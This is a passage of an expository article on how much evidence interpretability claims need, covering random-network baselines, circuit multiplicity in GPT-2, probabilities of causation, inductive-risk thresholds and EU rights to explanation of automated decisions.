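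Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the same method on many random networks with the same architecture. If $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

They tried this on three probing tasks, using 20 random networks for each. For the task about places, they randomised the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each word piece at the input.

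| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences (BERT) | Every layer does better, with large effects | No layer does significantly better, though the gap grows in later layers |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences (BERT) | Many layers do better | Only the middle layers do better, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | The embeddings alone do better, by about 100 standard deviations | The final layers do better, by about 25 standard deviations |

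The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it looks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and it rises to 0.095 if one of them matches the trained model. Reaching significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would take at least 239 random networks. The experiment could not establish that training taught BERT anything about sentiment, but this does not show that training taught it nothing.

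### What a random network stands for

Random-network controls became well known through work on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and showed that its saliency maps could still look plausible. A saliency map explains one prediction, so a researcher can apply this control to a single case by randomising the weights and checking whether the map for the same input changes.

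*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge which marked words had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. But the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the embedding of each word piece with fresh random numbers every time the word piece appeared. The descriptions seem to work because text has a regular structure, which a random network passes on or possibly strengthens.

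In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of word pieces, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. Earlier work had found clearer differences. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models, and they suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare. They claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

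A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the trained network but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. On a Google model with 2 billion parameters, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the fully trained ones, on a causal test of whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French.

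However, the baselines that came closest on these two measures were not very random. Each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move, the causal score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. The more convincing result comes from artificial data in which Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the true features.

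The right comparison therefore depends on the claim:

| Comparison | What a better score than the comparison supports |
|---|---|
| Trained network, shuffled labels | The activations carry information about the label |
| Network with all weights random | Training contributed something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The trained layers contributed something beyond the embeddings |
| Trained network, partly random autoencoder | Training the autoencoder contributed something |

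None of these comparisons can show which explanation of a trained network is right. A random network does not perform the Mary and John task, so it has no alternative mechanism to compare with the name movers. Méloux and colleagues call passing this kind of control "a very low bar".

### Severe tests

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo for a general version of this reasoning. Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. She calls such tests severe. A severe test also rarely fails true claims.

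Passing a test can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A high score for a feature's description is good evidence that the description fits the words that activate the feature, because a bad description would score poorly. But descriptions of features from random networks can score just as well, so a high score is poor evidence that the network learned the feature in training.

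Watson objects that popular methods for explaining single predictions, such as LIME and SHAP, give no error rates. The weights in LIME's linear model depend on the width of the area around the input that the model covers. In an example from Sandra Wachter and colleagues, one input feature has a positive, negative or zero weight for the same prediction, depending on the width. A researcher who tries several widths could find support for almost any explanation. Watson recommends examining how the weight and its uncertainty change with the width, and abandoning the linear model if they change a lot.

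Correlated inputs cause a similar problem. If a model's inputs include race and a postcode that predicts race, a test that changes both together can't establish which one the model used, so the explanation that it used the postcode would pass even if it were false. A more severe test would use cases in which the postcode predicts the wrong race.

Watson cites "anchors", a later method from the team that developed LIME, as a step in the right direction. An anchor is a rule such as "if these conditions hold, the prediction stays the same". The rule must hold with a set probability for inputs near the original, so it can turn out to be false, unlike a list of weights alone.

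### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the circuits that can reproduce one network's outputs, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

They tested every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and kept every interpretation that was consistent with the neurons' activations. This left an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total, and most were incompatible with one another. They also tried starting from two different algorithms for computing XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly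 as each algorithm predicted. This search found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one.

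These numbers may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can get them all right fairly easily, while a circuit for the Mary and John task has to handle thousands of sentences. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were tiny too. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

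Matching a single output is an even weaker test. Every circuit that is right on all four inputs is also right on each one, so at least 85 circuits reproduce any given output of the XOR network. A circuit that always outputs 1 would also pass on two of the four inputs, even though it doesn't compute XOR.

Several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network, since all of them may work. If people want to know what the network does, they need more tests. One option is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes.

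### Thousands of analyses of one task

Researchers who agree on the model and the task still have to choose how to search for a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful in that documentation only if a second competent analyst would report something compatible.

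Mahale varied seven choices, and took every option from a published implementation:

- the quantity that guides the search (7 options)
- the method of ablation (7)
- the kind of altered sentence, for the methods that use one (4)
- the measure that evaluates the circuit (4)
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (3)
- the version of the prompt (2)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (5)

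This gave 18,480 planned analyses. One of the seven search options crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program described each circuit in a standard statement of where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is.

Before the main run, Mahale registered the prediction that more than 20% of pairs of analyses would yield different statements. The result was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale also proposed that a claim should be considered fit for official documents only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, even on the most lenient standard.

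Further comparisons show how much of the disagreement comes from particular choices:

| What the statement covers | Which analyses are compared | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and size | All | 73.2% |
| Layers and size | Those with the same evaluation measure | 59.4% |
| Layers only | All | 57.3% |
| Layers only | Those with circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
| Layers only | Random circuits of the same size | 38.2% |

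Even 27.1% is above the 20% threshold, although the circuits agreed more than random ones did. Fixing the seed made almost no difference.

Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other. They may instead describe circuits of different sizes. A small circuit might contain mostly late heads, such as the name movers, while a larger one also includes the earlier heads that steer them. This would fit the large drop in disagreement when size is held fixed.

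The 73.2% probably also overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were correct about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Many analysts would reject such a circuit. However, the 27.1% includes the largest circuits, which all gave the same statement. For each circuit size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

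Bayat Makou and colleagues found with their copying task that circuits that share few connections can still do the same thing. Mahale's circuits had a median overlap of only 4%, so Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Low agreement is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, which hardly worked, but it stayed below 0.05 even for the largest, which were right about 95% of the time.

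The study covers only one model and one task. It is evidence of how unstable circuit claims can be, but other tasks or larger models could give quite different figures.

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that different methods should give the same explanation in comparable contexts, but that the methods could all agree and still be wrong. They therefore also require each method to explain related cases consistently. Probes and feature descriptions, for example, can both succeed on random networks, so agreement between them adds little evidence that a network learned a concept.

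### Different searches need different safeguards

When researchers explain one output, they mainly search through possible causes. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and each can take many replacement values. Suppose ablating a certain pair makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". That effect is exact, so it can't be a false positive in the way the salmon's voxels were. But if 300 other pairs have the same effect, presenting this one as "the reason" would be misleading. Researchers should report how many candidates they tried and how many had the same effect.

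A researcher can test an explanation of a single output on held-out interventions, since there are no held-out examples. They might find a head by setting its value to its average, then predict what will happen when they replace that value with the one from a sentence about Alice, before running the test. Random sets of heads in the trained model are a better comparison than a random network, which has no particular tendency to answer "Mary". It also helps to choose the output before looking inside the model and to report failed attempts, because a published example may be the one success among many prompts.

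To study a behaviour, the researcher chooses the sentences, the measure of success, the ablation method and the threshold. Each extra combination of these choices they try is another chance to find support for a false claim. Held-out inputs, preferably from new templates, can reveal that an explanation fits only the sentences used in the search. They help less when the measure of success is misleading, because it may mislead in the same way on new sentences.

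Researchers can guard against that by pre-registering the analysis and reporting every reasonable variant, so that readers can see when a conclusion depends on one measure. Mahale wrote two versions of the abstract in advance, one for each possible outcome. But the registered threshold turned out to be a poor choice. It rejected very few circuits under one of the four evaluation measures and most under the other three, so the first measure supplied 52% of the final results instead of 25%. Mahale kept the rule and reported the imbalance.

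When an explanation covers a class of models, researchers can also choose which models to include and what counts as the same mechanism. They can guard against this by developing the criterion on a few models, fixing it, and then testing it on models that played no part in the search. Mahale has registered a plan for a replication of this kind on Pythia-160M, including what would count as failure, before running any of it.

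## Carry evidence from general claims to single outputs and back

Researchers often know how a model handles a kind of input and want to explain one output, or have explained a few outputs and want to describe the general behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether causal claims about single cases can be inferred from general ones, or general ones from single cases. Statisticians have worked out how much can be inferred about a single case from an average.

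### Three views of how people learn about causes

Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Generic versus Single-case Causality*, distinguish three positions:

- David Hume, and more recently Elliott Sober, held that we learn general causal claims from many observations and then apply them to single cases. According to Hume, someone who watches one event follow another never sees a connection between them.
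- C. J. Ducasse held that we can observe causation in a single case, when one change is the only one to occur just before another in its immediate surroundings. General claims then rest on such cases.
- Ellery Eells held that very little, if anything, about one level follows from the other, so people have to learn about each from its own data.

People make well-known mistakes in both directions. Hitting a tree generally keeps a golf ball out of the hole, but occasionally a ball bounces off a tree and drops in, and then hitting the tree caused the success. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a language model head that usually helps can improve a particular prediction.

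Another mistake is the ecological fallacy, inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely than others to be literate, because they tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Similarly, a head might be most active on the sentence templates that a model handles best, while within each template it is most active on the sentences the model gets wrong.

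The atomistic fallacy is the reverse error, an unsound inference from individuals to the group. Suppose 100 people each pay £1 to enter a raffle for a single £200 prize. Ninety-nine of them lose £1, but the average entrant gains £1. Similarly, a head could slightly lower the right answer's score on 99 prompts and greatly raise it on one. The head would then help on average, but it would be wrong to say that it usually helps.

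In *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, Hausman (2010) rejects Eells's idea that there are two kinds of causation. He regards claims about types as generalisations about causal relations among tokens. The raffle shows that such a claim should specify what sort of generalisation it is, such as an average or a majority. Hausman's view also leaves open how people learn general claims. A drug trial can establish that a drug cures some patients without identifying any of them.

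### How autopsies combine the two levels

Russo and Williamson argue that autopsies refute all three positions as accounts of how people learn about causes. In a coroner's autopsy, the pathologist reasons from the general to the particular. If a body has a deep stab wound in the aorta, the pathologist uses general knowledge of the circulatory system to conclude that bleeding caused the death.

In academic autopsies, researchers use general knowledge to establish why each person died, then generalise from those deaths. One study of 48 people who had died in a hospice programme found pneumonia in 38. It was the major cause of death in 21 of these, contributed to death in 8 and was incidental in 9. The researchers concluded that pneumonia was the main direct cause of death among such patients. This conclusion required both general medical knowledge and findings about individual deaths.

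A follower of Hume could reply that causal knowledge must ultimately begin with general knowledge. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in deciding which inferences to trust today.

Generalising from single cases also requires evidence about the whole population. Russo and Williamson imagine a man whose unusual genes make a nightly glass of red wine fatal, while the same habit protects everyone else from heart disease. An autopsy could correctly show that wine killed him, but it would be wrong to conclude from his case that moderate drinking generally causes death.

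### What averages reveal about one right answer

Suppose a model answers 95% of prompts correctly with a certain head intact and 40% with the head ablated. With the head intact, it has just answered one of these prompts correctly. How likely is it that the model would have been wrong without the head? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, discuss essentially the same quantity for lawsuits, where a court may have to decide whether a drug caused one patient's illness.

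The averages limit the possible answers but don't give an exact one. With 1,000 prompts, the model is right on 950 when the head is intact and on 400 when it is ablated. At most 50 of those 400 can be prompts that the model got wrong with the head intact, because it got only 50 wrong.

| | Right without the head | Wrong without the head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the head | 350 to 400 | 550 to 600 | 950 |
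| Wrong with the head | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 50 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The head was therefore necessary for between 550 and 600 of the 950 right answers, or between about 58% and 63%. In general, if $p_1$ is the accuracy with the head and $p_0$ the accuracy without it, the probability of necessity $PN$ satisfies

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\leq\; PN \;\leq\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

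The range is narrow here only because the model is so accurate. If it were right on 60% of prompts with the head and 40% without it, the range would be 33% to 100%. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ann, who took aspirin for a headache and recovered. In a large trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%.

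These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The prompt comes from the same distribution as the ones behind the averages, and the researcher knows nothing else that sets it apart.
- The prompts with the head intact are comparable to those with it ablated. Using the same prompts for both guarantees this.
- The averages are exact. If they came from only 100 prompts, the sampling error in the 40% alone would be about 10 percentage points either way, which is more than the width of the range.
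- "Necessary" refers to this particular ablation. If a backup head takes over, the original head counts as unnecessary even if it supplied the answer.

Tian and Pearl show that the limits can't be narrowed without more data or stronger assumptions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still presents their bounds as tight. One stronger assumption is monotonicity, which here means that ablating the head never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and it would make the probability exactly 58%. Dawid and colleagues call monotonicity a strong assumption, perhaps too strong, and it is doubtful for language models because some heads lower the right answer's score.

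Knowing more about the case can change the answer a great deal. Suppose half the prompts use template A and half use template B, and accuracy with the head is 95% on both. Without the head, accuracy falls to 75% on A and 5% on B, which still averages 40%. The head was necessary for 21% to 26% of the right answers on A and at least 95% of those on B. Someone who knows the template shouldn't use the overall figure of about 60%.

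Knowing the mechanism can also help. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, the recovery rates are the same as in the aspirin trial, but researchers have also measured an intermediate step through which the treatment works. This lowers the upper limit from 100% to 76%, even though nobody has measured that step in the patient.

### Test the single case when possible

In medicine, general evidence about a treatment usually gives only a range for the probability that it caused a particular patient's outcome. Ann took the aspirin, so nobody can observe what would have happened to the same headache without it. Dawid and colleagues sympathise with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability that the treatment caused the outcome between 0.4 and 0.8.

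A researcher studying a neural network can ablate the head, rerun the prompt, and see whether the answer becomes wrong. The result replaces the 58% to 63% range, which was what the researcher could infer before running the test. Hume's argument has less force here because he was thinking of people who can only watch one event follow another.

The researcher may not need a new run. If both averages came from the same 1,000 prompts, the existing results show which answers changed, so the researcher can fill in every cell of the table exactly. The results would also show whether monotonicity holds, which no drug trial can establish. Publishing them prompt by prompt would let readers look up individual cases instead of calculating limits from two percentages.

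The same goes for facts about the case itself. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) considers cases where it is uncertain whether a patient was exposed to a suspected cause, and multiplies the probability of causation by the probability of exposure. By contrast, a researcher can check directly whether a head attended to "Mary" on a particular run.

Averages are still useful to people who can't rerun the model on the exact prompt, for example because the company keeps its weights private or nobody saved the prompt. But relying on averages is risky when a direct test is available. Russo and Williamson warn that doctors often misidentify the cause of death without an autopsy, and cite a finding that at least a third of death certificates in the UK and US are wrong.

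With a direct test, we still need general knowledge. For example, the evidence that the head copies names still comes from other sentences, just as the pathologist's understanding of a stab wound comes from other bodies.

### Generalise from explained outputs

Suppose a researcher makes attribution graphs for 40 prompts and can make sense of 10, about the success rate Anthropic's researchers reported, and all 10 show the same mechanism. The other 30 prompts may work differently, so the graphs establish only that the model uses the mechanism on between 25% and 100% of the 40 prompts. If the 10 were a random sample, the 95% lower bound on the share of prompts involving the mechanism would be 74%, but they are the prompts on which the method worked.

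Choosing striking examples causes the same problem. A researcher might pick the prompts with the most surprising outputs, the strongest activations or the clearest graphs. If such prompts tend to involve a particular mechanism, that mechanism will look more common than it is. Adding more examples chosen the same way would make the error look better supported.

Random sampling removes this bias if the researcher specifies the distribution, draws the prompts before looking inside the model and reports every result. The researcher can then calculate the sampling error. For example, if the 48 hospice patients had been a random sample, the 44% who died mainly of pneumonia would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 58%. However, such autopsies require the family's consent, so the patients may not have been typical.

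Even a random sample becomes a selected one if the unreadable graphs are left out. It is better to use the readable graphs to form a hypothesis and then test it on all 40 prompts with a simpler intervention, such as swapping the names. Like an academic autopsy study, this uses single cases to support a general claim and general knowledge to investigate the remaining cases.

Random samples can also miss rare mechanisms. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a mechanism that the model uses on 1% of prompts. Researchers can search for rare failures deliberately, but they should report those cases separately because cases found this way can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

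Counting how often a feature is active is also a poor substitute for counting how often it affects the output. A feature could be active on most prompts but affect the output on far fewer, just as pneumonia was present in 79% of the hospice patients but was the major cause of death in 44%.

### Agreement between two halves of a sample

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) combines explanations of single images into explanations of behaviours. A behaviour here is a set of images that a classifier treats alike, such as images of trucks that it misclassifies.

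For each image, they look for two kinds of explanation based on concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". One kind is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when they erase all the others from the model's internal representation. The other is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. They then count how many images each explanation applies to.

To test whether the common explanations depend on the choice of images, they randomly split the images for one behaviour into two groups. They listed up to five of the most frequent explanations in each group and measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index. The most frequent explanations were stable in most cases. The measure is strict because it treats two explanations as different if they differ by even one concept.

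For each of the four behaviours that the paper discusses in detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Many other explanations applied to only a few images. When the researchers mixed images from different behaviours, individual explanations covered a smaller share, which suggests that they were specific to the original behaviour.

Agreement between random halves of the images is good evidence that an explanation doesn't depend on a few unusual images. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the concepts in the explanation, because any systematic error in the method would affect both halves. For one satellite-photograph classifier, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for why it correctly identified annual crops. The researchers treat such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. But the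 way they represent or erase concepts might also be responsible, and splitting the images couldn't show which explanation is right.

An explanation that applies to nearly every image may still be one of many valid explanations for each, since some of the searches found hundreds per image. The study also left out images for which the erasure methods couldn't preserve the prediction even with every concept kept, so its results describe only the images that the method could handle.

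### Circuits for one prompt and for a whole task

Several recent studies compare circuits found from single prompts with circuits found by averaging over a task. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) found that averaging had a practical advantage on the Mary and John task. They limited each circuit to 1,000 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Circuits found from a single sentence recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that sentence, while the whole-task circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because errors on different sentences can cancel in a dataset average. Wu and Barez suggest that the scores used to select connections are noisy for a single prompt, and that averaging reduces the noise.

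They got better results by finding candidate circuits with other prompts and testing each one on the original prompt. For multiple-choice exam questions, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit from each version, and kept the one that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original. With only 1.3% of a Llama model's connections, these circuits scored 0.6 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 52% of the connections to do as well. Averaging each connection's scores over all ten versions was no better than using the original alone, possibly because it gave less weight to connections that mattered only for the original wording.

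The researchers tested the winning circuit on that question and found it was enough to reproduce much of the model's behaviour. Choosing the best of ten doesn't show that no other circuit could do the same. For one Mary and John sentence, Wu and Barez compared the whole-task circuit with circuits from that sentence and nine similar ones, allowing 500 connections in each. Only 66 connections appeared in all of the circuits, which they take as preliminary evidence of a shared core.

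How much of a single-prompt circuit belongs to the whole-task circuit depends heavily on the size of the components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these. With one search method, the results were:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
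|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Is the circuit specific to its task? | Hardly: ablating it hurt the task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits | Much more so |

A whole-task claim about heads and MLP blocks therefore usually fits a single prompt, but largely because the same MLP blocks appear in the circuits for many tasks. It explains little about how the model does this particular task. A whole-task claim about neurons explains more about the task, but it leaves out nearly all the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit.

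The same head may respond to different information in different prompts, even when it appears in every circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the signals that determine where each head attends on individual Mary and John sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names, with no clear subdivision by wording. When the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary", head 9 in layer 9 received a signal that seemed to mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair. With "Mary and John", that cue was unavailable, so the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

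The claim "this head moves the name" could therefore be right for both orders, while an explanation of how the head finds the name would be right for only one. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote and judged them. Franco and colleagues also traced only sentences that the model they studied completed correctly. They summarised each group with the circuit that had the smallest average distance from the others, which is a better basis for a general description than the most striking example.

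Averaging before looking at single prompts can hide such differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for each task worked badly on the other. A circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the boxes, compared with the box circuit's 0.60. But 70% of its connections came from just one of the two original circuits, and only 28% from both, so a researcher who saw only the high scores might have wrongly concluded that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

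Variants of a single task can also differ. Among 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other in 43 pairs, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7. The paper therefore recommends grouping prompts by which connections matter on each one and finding a circuit for each group. This grouping completely separated prompts from different tasks and largely separated the variants in the 7 pairs where neither circuit worked on the other. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so grouping can suggest that a task involves several mechanisms but can't establish it without further tests.

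## Decide how much evidence each use requires

An explanation that has passed every test is still only probable, so someone has to decide whether it is probable enough for a given use. That decision depends on the amount of evidence, but evidence of the wrong kind doesn't help, however many prompts it covers. With the right kind of evidence, a researcher can estimate the probability that the explanation is true and compare it with the probability the use requires.

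### What an error would cost

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be (quoted in Fantl and McGrath, 2009). Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) sets out Hempel's reasoning. A scientist can make an error by accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and nobody can choose a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without deciding how bad each error would be.

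A threshold follows from these four outcomes. Let $p$ be the probability that an explanation is true, $C_A$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. "Rejecting" an explanation here means acting as if nobody had established it, which is not the same as calling it false. The expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_A$ for accepting and $p\,C_R$ for rejecting, so accepting is better when

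$$(1-p)\,C_A < p\,C_R \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R}$$

If wrongly accepting an explanation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

Bayes' rule then shows how strong the evidence has to be:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{C_A}{C_R} \times \frac{P(\text{not } H)}{P(H)}$$

With a threshold of 90% and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must exceed 9, so one positive result from the earlier ablation test, which has a ratio of 16, is enough. For a component found by searching through 1,000, with prior odds of 1 to 199, the ratio must exceed 1,791. That takes three independent positive results, since two give a combined ratio of only 256.

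Some philosophers deny that scientists should weigh the consequences of error. Ernan McMullin thought the people who apply the science should do this. A researcher would then report that an explanation is 92% probable and let a bank or a court decide whether that is high enough to act on. Douglas replies that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists also risk errors earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. The people who use the results never see those choices.

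Her example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter level of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Interpretability researchers make the same trade-off when they set a cut-off for including heads in a circuit. They can leave the final threshold to the user, but the 92% figure already depends on their choices.

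### One decision about one person

Nora, the job applicant in Kasirzadeh's example, wants to know why a hiring algorithm rejected her. Suppose someone proposes that it rejected her because of a career break. With invented costs, the threshold depends on what would happen next:

| What happens if people accept the explanation | Cost of wrong acceptance | Cost of wrong rejection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
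| Someone rereads Nora's application | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The company compensates Nora | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The company dismisses the employee who set up the algorithm | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Every row has the same explanation and the same evidence. If the explanation is 60% probable, the company should reread the application and compensate Nora, but it should not dismiss anyone.

It should also rerun the algorithm on her application without the career break, because this takes almost no effort. If the decision changes, the break almost certainly made a difference, given the rest of her application. Dismissing the employee would require further evidence, since the rerun doesn't show who was responsible for the penalty or whether they knew about it.

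### A claim that people rely on many times

Now suppose a bank believes that its lending model ignores applicants' postcodes, and wants to stop checking each decision for postcode bias. If the belief is false, dropping the check costs an average of €6 per application in unfair decisions. If it is true, keeping the check wastes €2 per application. The threshold for one application is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. For $N$ applications it is

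$$\frac{6N}{6N + 2N} = 75\%$$

The number of applications cancels out, because repetition multiplies the cost of both errors.

The number of applications does affect how much the bank should spend on further tests. If the belief is 80% probable, dropping the check is the better choice, with an expected cost of 0.2 × €6 = €1.20 per application. A perfect test would remove that cost, so it is worth up to €1.20 for one application and up to €120,000 for 100,000. The bank might reasonably act at once for one application but investigate further for 100,000, even though the threshold is the same.

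The threshold changes if the two costs grow at different rates. If the bank would notice a wrong acceptance after 10,000 of the 100,000 applications but would never discover that the checks were unnecessary, wrong acceptance would cost €60,000 and wrong rejection would still cost €200,000. The threshold would fall to 23%. If the unfair decisions all affected the same neighbourhoods, the harm might be twice the sum of the individual harms, and the threshold would rise to 12/14, or about 86%.

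### Whether the threshold should depend on the level

One position is that every claim should meet the same probability threshold, perhaps 95%, and only the kind of evidence should differ between levels. Readers would know what "established" meant without knowing how the result would be used. This suits publication, where often no particular action follows. Hempel thought the outcomes in such cases should be judged by the goals of science, such as a reliable and systematic body of knowledge. But with a fixed threshold of 95%, Nora would not get a second reading of her application if the explanation was 90% probable, and the threshold would be too low for a use that required 99%.

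A higher bar for general claims is justified when the harm from errors grows faster than the savings, or when many systems would fail together because their owners relied on the same claim about a class of models. Others would set a higher bar because an error recurs wherever people apply the claim, but the bank example shows that repetition alone doesn't justify this. People also use general explanations as priors when they explain single outputs, so one mistake can spread to people who never check where the prior came from. But repeated use also gives people more chances to notice the mistake.

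A third position is that claims about single outputs need stronger evidence when someone's rights or a finding of misconduct depends on them. The formula supports this for the employee who might lose a job, but not for every case that involves rights, because Nora's interest in fair treatment lowered the threshold for rereading her application to 10%. General claims can also be accusations, and one such as "This company's algorithm penalises career breaks" could do more damage than a claim about one applicant.

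The threshold for evidence should therefore depend on the stakes of each use, whether the claim is type-level or token-level. A high threshold may be easier to meet for a claim about a single output, though, because a researcher with access to the model can often test it directly.

### Legal duties to explain

European Union law has separate duties for individual decisions and for general documentation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her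 "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, although the assessment had found the opposite.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

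Such a statement is a token-level claim about inputs, and the firm can test it by recalculating the score with changed data, without studying the system's internals. But the words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. "Equal weighting" does not explain CK's result if the real calculation worked differently.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive more information, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores produced by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked the explanation of her score against many other decisions.

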